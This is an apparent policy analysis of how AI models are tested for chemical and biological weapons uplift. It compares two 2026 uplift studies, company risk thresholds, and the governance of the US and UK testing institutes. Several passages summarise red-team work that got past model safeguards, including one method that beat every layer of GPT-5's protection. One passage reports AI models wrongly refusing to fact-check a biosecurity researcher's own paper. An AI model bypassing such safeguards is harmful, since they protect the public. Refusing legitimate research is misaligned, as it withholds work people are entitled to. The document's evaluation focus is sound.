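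Even the format of an answer can affect a model's score. Meta's team found that two models sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so it used another model to extract the intended answers before marking them. A team that skipped this step would have marked some correct answers wrong.

The last two checks concern what the testers conclude from their numbers. If chance explains the gap, at least one result will have a wide margin of error, and the margins will usually overlap. If different thresholds explain it, the testers will accept each other's figures and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. If none of the eight checks explains the gap, there is good reason to pay for an independent repeat.

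### A laboratory trial and a computer study

Two studies from February 2026 appear to disagree sharply about how much models help beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports on the laboratory trial run by Active Site. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

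Participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues treated growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus as the three core tasks. They gave participants goals but no procedures, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

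Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They describe the benefit as modest, which is a fair reading of the estimate, but the interval is also consistent with no benefit.

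*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions, using models for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer computer-based tasks either with or without models. Across eight sets of tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them.

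Beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts used the internet but no models, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. A different time limit might have changed the comparison.

The eight checks narrow down the possible reasons for the disagreement.

| Check | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
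| Model version | Leading models of mid-2025, with newer ones added near the end | Mostly the same generation, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Safeguards on |
| Elicitation | Four hours of training in using models | Some participants had experience of testing or prompting models |
| Task | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Questions and computer tasks lasting up to 13 hours |
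| Participants and baseline | 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, compared with internet only | 57 beginners in biology, compared with internet only |
| Scoring | Completion of three core tasks | Mainly the share of correct answers |
| Precision | 1.4 times per typical task, interval 0.74 to 2.62 | Odds ratio of 4.16, interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Threshold | No company's threshold applied | No company's threshold applied |

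The studies used similar model versions, and the one with more safeguards found the larger effect, which is the opposite of what safeguards would be expected to cause. Those safeguards seem to have hindered few participants. Nearly 90% were counted as having met no barrier, though that figure includes anyone who didn't mention one.

Elicitation probably explains part of the gap. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model judge whether their cells looked healthy. But participants who uploaded more images, or used models more heavily, were not clearly better at growing cells. Beginners in the computer study also didn't get the most out of the models. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49%, while people using models scored 25%.

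The task better explains why the results disagree. Models could give laboratory participants step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often listed the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants also had to learn physical skills, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

One result from the computer study supports this explanation. On a long virology task, people with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, so a model couldn't help much by finding it. The evidence is flawed because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. Still, it suggests that models helped most when finding information was the main obstacle.

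The headline numbers also make the disagreement look larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues write that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of success in one group by the odds in the other. Their accuracy was about 3.5 times as high. The difference between the two measures grows as success becomes more common. In the laboratory trial, for example, people with models were 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells, which is an odds ratio of about 1.8.

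Zhang and colleagues' interval runs from roughly 2.4 to 5.3 on the same measure as the laboratory estimate. It barely overlaps with the laboratory interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But both results can be right if models help people much more with answering questions than with laboratory work.

A large gain on written questions can also produce a laboratory gain that is hard to detect. Suppose only one in ten people who can answer a difficult biology question can also do the laboratory work. If models raise the share of people who answer correctly from 5% to 17%, the share who succeed in the laboratory rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. In groups the size of Hong and colleagues', about one person would succeed with models and probably no one would without them.

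### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues' main result is also too imprecise to rule out an important effect. If two more people in the model group had finished the core tasks, that group would have done better than the comparison group.

Suppose models really do double the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, called 80% power, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each group:

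(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 320.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. The trial had 77 people in one group and 76 in the other, less than a quarter of the number required.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only whether models help. That lowers the required sample size to about 250 people per group, still more than three times the number they had.

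The researchers had expected the trial to be large enough. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks proved harder than almost everyone thought. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

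"No significant difference" does not mean that the two groups would do equally well in a larger trial. If one tester reports a significant gain and another reports none, they should compare effect sizes and confidence intervals before concluding that their results disagree.

A future trial could recruit 640 people, but the cost would be hard to justify if the models were out of date before it finished. A trial that measured a more common outcome could be smaller. It would need about 200 people per group to detect the difference that Hong and colleagues saw in growing cells, from 55.3% to 68.8%.

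Researchers can also record how far each person gets. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and the model group was ahead on 21 of them. People who reach one step are more likely to reach the next, so the 22 results aren't independent, but they contain much more information than nine completions. However, getting further through a procedure may not make anyone more dangerous if they still can't finish it.

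### The same finding under three companies' thresholds

Even testers who agree on an effect and its size may classify it differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel weapons (CB-2). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has three categories, CB 1 to CB 3, whose numbers don't match Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "High" and "Critical".

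| Label | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated in the definition |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | Develop and use novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
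| Meta CB 1 | People with low or moderate skill | Get known weapons of medium impact | What is possible without general-purpose AI |
| Meta CB 2 | Highly skilled people | Get high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones | What is possible without general-purpose AI |
| Meta CB 3 | Highly skilled people | Develop high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | What is possible without general-purpose AI |
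| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or have the model make a regulated or novel biological one | Not stated in the definition |

Suppose again that growing yeast were dangerous, and that an ordinary strain counted as a known weapon of medium impact. In a large trial of science undergraduates, 10% grow a healthy culture using only today's internet, and 20% do so when they also have a model. The model does not help experienced brewers develop a new strain.

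This finding fits Meta's CB 1 best. If Meta judged that the model could "substantially contribute" to the threat, it would rate the model's overall risk as high and release it only with safeguards. OpenAI's "High" describes an ability rather than overall risk, but the finding would probably count as High there too, because the gain would look at least as large compared with the tools of 2021.

Anthropic might not count the finding as CB-1. The students have the right background, but a medium-impact weapon may not be capable of catastrophic damage, and growing the yeast is only part of making and using the weapon. None of the three companies would put the finding in a higher category, because the model did not help experts with anything new.

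Now suppose the model helps only experienced brewers, and only with a known, high-impact strain. Meta would classify this as CB 2. Under a strict reading, it would cross neither of Anthropic's thresholds, since the brewers are not beginners and the strain is not novel, and it would be neither High nor Critical at OpenAI. In practice the companies may read their definitions more broadly. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1, partly because its information saved even experts substantial time.

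These definitions, like the threshold that six companies share, don't specify how much help is too much. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that "High" could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic admits that it can't yet say in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Testers also have to check the date of a definition. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic reworded CB-2 in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect in May 2026. The wording changed from assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old description and not the new one.

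Meta's report on Code World Model, dated May 2026, still used the company's older framework, in which CB2 covered only biological weapons, while the current CB 2 also covers chemical weapons. OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025, and the company was rewriting its framework by August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Testers can avoid much of this confusion by reporting who the model helped, with what, how much, and compared with what. Each company can then apply its own definition. If testers report only that a model reached "CB2", that could mean at least two quite different things.

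### From test scores to real-world risk

Two testers can resolve all these differences and still not know how likely the model is to contribute to an attack. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) introduces his review of hundreds of papers, in which he examines what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner, a University of Virginia researcher who used to work for Signature Science, has published the review as a preprint and is still looking for peer reviewers.

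He found one example of the gap by accident when he asked AI models to check the facts in his draft. Nearly all of them refused at some point because of its subject. A test that counts refusals might record these as working safeguards, even though they only kept a biosecurity researcher from checking his own paper.

Laboratory trials are closer to real conditions than written tests, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating theirs as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. This made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. But unlike a real attacker, participants could not study the tasks outside their sessions or ask another person for help. The trial could therefore overstate or understate the risk, and nobody knows which.

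Developers that rely on benchmarks mostly defend them as an early warning. OpenAI says frequent releases require tests it can run quickly, with occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests still work. Meta does further testing, including expert red-teaming, when scores rise. Both companies set out these policies before Turner's review appeared, but their reasoning is still a good answer to part of his concern, because a developer can use a benchmark to decide when to look more closely even if it doesn't measure risk accurately.

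The 2025 evidence partly supports them. Models scored high on biology benchmarks, and forecasters expected beginners to benefit much more in the laboratory than they did. That warning came too early, which costs money and may delay a release but is safer than warning too late.

Benchmarks that test a model alone can also underestimate what a person could do with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions in the computer study, people using models scored 28%, while the best model working alone scored 21%. Some participants had found questions from this set online, which may have inflated their scores, but the result is still a reason to include people in some tests. Zhang and colleagues want long studies of people using models to continue alongside benchmarks.

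Those studies have to be recent to be useful as a check. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. In August 2026, Anthropic said its Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others, according to Hindustan Times. No published laboratory trial of similar size has tested beginners with a model that strong. An institute could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory, trained staff and an approved study design ready. It could then repeat a few of the more common steps whenever benchmark scores rise sharply.

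## Reporting findings and keeping the testers independent

A result that passes these checks still has to reach someone who can act on it. The developer usually learns of it first, other government officials may learn of it next, and the public learns last, if at all.

### What developers do with a finding

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account in September 2025 of how they had used findings from the two institutes. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI says that since May the UK institute had been testing the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI addressed some by changing its software and others by changing how it enforced its policies. It also further trained its classifiers, the automated filters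 that look for dangerous requests and answers.

The US centre's main contribution was in computer security. It found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that block requests about weapons. The institutes found several kinds of weakness, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because blocking a single attack would not have stopped similar ones.

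Both accounts suggest that feedback works well when the problem is a gap in a filter. The developer can close the gap in days, and the testers can then check whether it stays closed. But the companies wrote these accounts and chose which weaknesses to mention, so they don't show how often a report led to no change.

A finding about a model's knowledge is harder to act on. If testers show that a model is better than a microbiologist at explaining why yeast cultures died, the developer has no bug to fix. It could filter its training data and train a new model, which takes months. It could add safeguards or offer the model to fewer people. It could also release the model as planned and explain why it thinks the risk is acceptable. The two accounts from 2025 were mostly about safeguards, so they offer little evidence of how companies handle findings about knowledge.

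### Who decides on release

The developer decides whether to release a model, unless a law restricts the release. The main exception is in the EU, where the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. The British and American institutes can tell a developer what they found, but they cannot require it to act.

In 2026, however, the US government did more than advise. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Five Democratic senators said OpenAI had also limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. In a letter on 3 August, they called this approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy.

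A test result could therefore now contribute to a government restriction, but the administration has not published what kind of result would be enough, who would weigh it or how a company could challenge the decision. If a chem-bio test had contributed to either restriction, outsiders could not have known. The senators wanted Congress to write the process into law, which would at least make the rules public.

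Members of Congress have proposed giving the government clearer powers. In July, they proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Six House members from both parties also proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Neither proposal had become law by the end of November. At that time, a business leaders' group was still calling for a power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

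Such a power would make findings harder to ignore but might also make them harder to obtain. When a developer's engineers help testers get the best performance from a model, they are partly helping to build the case against releasing it. If the result could lead to a ban, the company's lawyers would probably want to attend every technical discussion. The problem would affect the US centre most, since NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Congress could reduce the problem by giving a different agency the power to stop a release. That agency would use the centre's findings as evidence but would have to make its own decision.

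### Other parts of government

Weapons specialists and security officials also need to hear about a serious chem-bio finding. In the US, the TRAINS taskforce was the main channel for this until the summer of 2026.

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order that asks developers to submit advanced models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, the order was a win for Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who both wanted testing to give more weight to security. Some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that the US centre was already doing. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the centre.

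Giving security officials more say in decisions could help with chemical and biological risk, since they can see the intelligence that makes a finding worrying. But Cairncross's job is cybersecurity, and published accounts of the new review focus on hacking, so a worrying biology result could reach an office with few people able to interpret it. The administration could avoid this by naming a biosecurity official who must see every such result, but it has not announced one.

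### What the public can read

The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers the whole field, drawing on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. It reports that models first matched PhD-level experts on the institute's open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and that by late 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher than the experts. They were also up to 90% better than such experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

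The report also covers planning by beginners, who were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology task with a model as with the internet alone. But in Hong and colleagues' 2025 laboratory trial, beginners who had to carry out the work rather than plan it gained much less, if anything.

The institute reports that its testers needed about ten minutes to find a general weakness in one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours to find one in a model released six months later. This is encouraging, but the testers found such weaknesses in every system they tested, so the safeguards were still not secure.

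These figures show the overall trend better than any single test could. They are less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular product, because the institute describes trends across models rather than judging each one. "Up to" also refers to the best result, which may come from one model on one set of questions. The December 2025 report is now a year old, which is a long time in this field.

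The US centre, by contrast, names the models in its public evaluations, but these have concentrated on Chinese models and on subjects such as hacking and censorship. It can release chem-bio results on named models when it chooses to, as it did with the biology scores in the two joint reports of 2024.

Other findings appear only in a developer's system card, the report that a company publishes with a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, disclosed that both institutes had tested the model's chemical and biological abilities as well as its safeguards. It briefly summarised the UK institute's safeguard findings. The testers had got past the model's own refusals in several ways, and OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the resulting answers. One method had got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was fixing it. The card did not include either institute's results on the model's chemical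 and biological abilities.

A system card comes out on release day, when people are deciding whether to use the model. But the company chooses which findings to include and how to word them, and readers can't tell whether the testers would agree. An institute could solve much of this by publishing a short statement on the same day. It would list the subjects it had tested and say whether the developer's summary was fair, without adding hazardous detail. The institutes did more than this in their joint reports of 2024.

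### The US centre in 2026

The US centre lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign four days into the job. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal they blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him in late April and resigned in July, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but an official said the appointment was always supposed to be temporary.

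Arvind Raman then became acting director. He had taken charge of NIST only a few weeks earlier, so he had two demanding jobs at once. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still did not have one in November, the Associated Press reported.

The centre also began to publish less regularly. White House officials told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. In June, Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing assessments of models while the administration put the new order into effect. The centre kept testing models internally and working with other agencies.

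On 3 August the White House said it had finished the testing framework the order required. Three months later, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The instruction sounds temporary, and finishing the framework might have been a natural point to resume publishing.

The description is a little too broad, because the centre's staff were still writing and publishing. In late July the centre and its British counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, and NIST's website has an item about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August. After taking its new name in the autumn, the centre issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and it published its draft on uplift studies on 24 November. With some exceptions, though, it seems to have stopped regularly publishing results on particular models.

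The exceptions provide little information about models' chemical and biological risk. The Kimi K3 assessment was about hacking, and the guidance on running uplift studies does not include the centre's test results.

Congress began to ask about this on 13 August, when Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He asked why the two directors had left and why the administration had blocked reports. He was mainly worried about Chinese models. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and, as appropriate, publish its findings, but Khanna said it had stopped publishing them. He did not ask about biology, and so far nobody in Congress seems to have asked publicly for the centre's chem-bio results.

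Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials gave the Associated Press a vaguer account, saying that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

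### A small budget

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its UK counterpart gets. Its budget has been the same for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, while the number of companies and models to test has grown. The centre has to use this money for its work on weapons, hacking, foreign models and technical standards. Even if NIST spends up to the ceiling on its agreements with five chem-bio suppliers over the full five years, the average yearly cost will equal about 6% of the centre's budget.

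A small budget also makes hiring difficult. Kratsios told a House committee in July that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in industry. He wanted talented people to come to the government for limited "tours of duty" and agreed that the centre could use more money.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure as an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported him.

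Establishing the centre in law might matter more than the extra $10 million, because an administration can now rename it, reorganise it or give its work to another office without asking Congress. A law could also require the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed period, with hazardous details removed. Officials could not then legally stop publication unless the law was changed.

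### Interference or influence?

Critics told the Associated Press that the executive branch might politicise decisions about risks such as bioweapons, and that the centre's findings could be altered or softened to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter to justify secrecy and executive discretion.

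On 19 August the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy, and the new version dropped commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). That letter is mainly about economic and census statistics, but another letter about the same change, from Senator Wyden's office (2026), lists NIST among the scientific bodies that the department oversees. So a scientist at the centre who believed that officials were holding back a finding for political reasons would have weaker rules to appeal to.

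Others think, plausibly, that a move towards the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A finding that stays in a small office at NIST may change nothing, whereas officials who report to Kratsios and Cairncross can raise it with people who advise the president. The White House might also settle disputes between agencies more easily. If a model gave real help with a biological weapon, most people would want the government to hear about it quickly, even if the report stayed secret for a while.

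OpenAI's position complicates the critics' argument that the administration was protecting developers from embarrassing findings. The company urged officials to preserve the centre's powers and give it more resources. It may have acted out of public spirit, or it may have preferred a cooperative technical office to security officials who might delay a release. Some of the resistance to testing came instead from investors within the administration. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, could slow deployment.

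Both readings could be true, since the centre could gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to publish results that the White House dislikes. There is good evidence that officials restricted what it published, but no public evidence that anyone changed a finding. With so few findings public, though, such a change would be hard to notice.

The administration could help settle the question by appointing a permanent director with technical experience and letting the centre publish its results on American models as well as Chinese ones. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies and of the White House's links to the industry, according to Lau and colleagues. The chairs could also ask to see the centre's chem-bio findings in a classified session and compare them with what developers told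 the public.

### More money in Britain, and a new lab

The UK government, by contrast, announced another £120 million for its institute's testing and research on 24 October 2026, Eastern Eye reported. Even spread over four years, the increase alone would be £30 million a year, more than the US centre's entire budget.

The government announced a separate organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab, on the same day. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will use advanced AI to help the UK understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, including those that AI makes worse. It will begin by working to detect new threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures.

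The UK institute tests models to find out how much they could help an attacker, so that developers can restrict them in time. The lab will instead use models to help defenders, including when those restrictions have failed or a disease has emerged naturally. Guerra, who built up the US government's testing capacity at NIST before she joined RAND, argues that biosecurity needs many layers because attackers can get around any single one. Her team's strategy has nine layers, as she explains in an interview with RAND (2026). On this view, both testing and defence are worth funding, and a good vaccine programme doesn't reduce the need to test models.

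The lab and the institute could still learn from each other. A scientist who uses a model every day to design treatments will notice when a new version becomes much better at biology, perhaps before a benchmark shows it. That would help the institute's testers, since many of the same abilities could help an attacker. But the Cabinet Office mentions the institute only as an example of how the lab will recruit and operate, and lists other agencies as the lab's partners. The two bodies will also want to hire some of the same biologists.

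The lab's funding includes £100 million of public money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will contribute research and tools.

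Up to two-thirds of the £300 million headline figure is therefore not cash. Credits are useful to a lab that plans to run a lot of AI, but the lab can spend them only with the company that gave them, so they can't pay for a virologist or a freezer. They also cost the donor less than their face value, because a company charges more for its services than the computing costs.

Much about the lab is undecided. When the government announced the plan, it had not named a director, a site or a start date, and it did not say how many years the £100 million would cover (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The same sum would provide £50 million a year for two years or £10 million a year for ten. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, but the Cabinet Office has yet to say who will sit on the committee or who will control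 the models that the lab receives. These models may refuse fewer biology questions than the public versions, as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 does, so the lab will need strict rules about who can use them.

### Depending on the companies

The lab's credits are part of a wider problem. Public bodies get models from the companies they are supposed to assess, compete with them for staff, and now receive valuable services from some of them. Earlier in October, Nvidia also pledged $250 million worth of computing power for AI safety research in the UK.

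Relying on a developer for access to its models can influence testers even if the company never threatens anyone. An institute waiting for a developer's next model might delay a report that would embarrass the developer, or soften a sentence in it, to protect the relationship. Outsiders would never know, and the staff might believe they were just being careful. The Next Web makes a similar point about the US centre, which has no legal power to demand a model and so relies on the goodwill of the companies it examines.

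Staffing creates a similar pressure. The people best able to test a leading model have often worked for a company that builds one, and those who join the government for a short term may expect to go back. Long notice periods before returning to industry would help, but they would deter some of the few qualified people.

Dependence on developers has not prevented critical findings. The accounts from September 2025 describe serious weaknesses, which the companies allowed to be made public. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says the institute found general weaknesses in every system it tested. But the companies had already fixed most of the problems described in the September accounts, and the UK report covers the whole industry. A harder test of the testers' independence would be reporting a weakness in one named model that its developer did not want to fix.

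Another reply is that the lab will not judge any company's models, so credits for the lab do not make the institute more lenient. This is mostly right, and separating the two organisations was sensible, but the same ministers are responsible for both. A minister who had just thanked a company for £100 million might be less keen to hear that its latest model was dangerous. The government could reduce the temptation by publishing the terms of each donation and confirming that a company can't withdraw its credits over something the institute publishes.

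Public bodies could also refuse all company help, but chem-bio testers would then lose the helpful-only models and the engineers' advice, and would probably underestimate the risk. Financial dependence is the easiest kind to end, because a government can fund the testing itself. The £120 million for the UK institute and Obernolte's bill would both help. Dependence on companies for access is the hardest to end, and doing so probably requires a legal power like the Commission's to back up the voluntary agreements.

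Legal powers and public money would not protect testers from their own government. In the US in 2026, the known restrictions on what the centre could publish came from the White House, while at least one of the companies it tests was asking for the centre to be strengthened. Burns lost his job after four days, apparently because he had worked for a developer that the administration disliked. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would protect the centre against such dismissals and restrictions, and neither would cost much.
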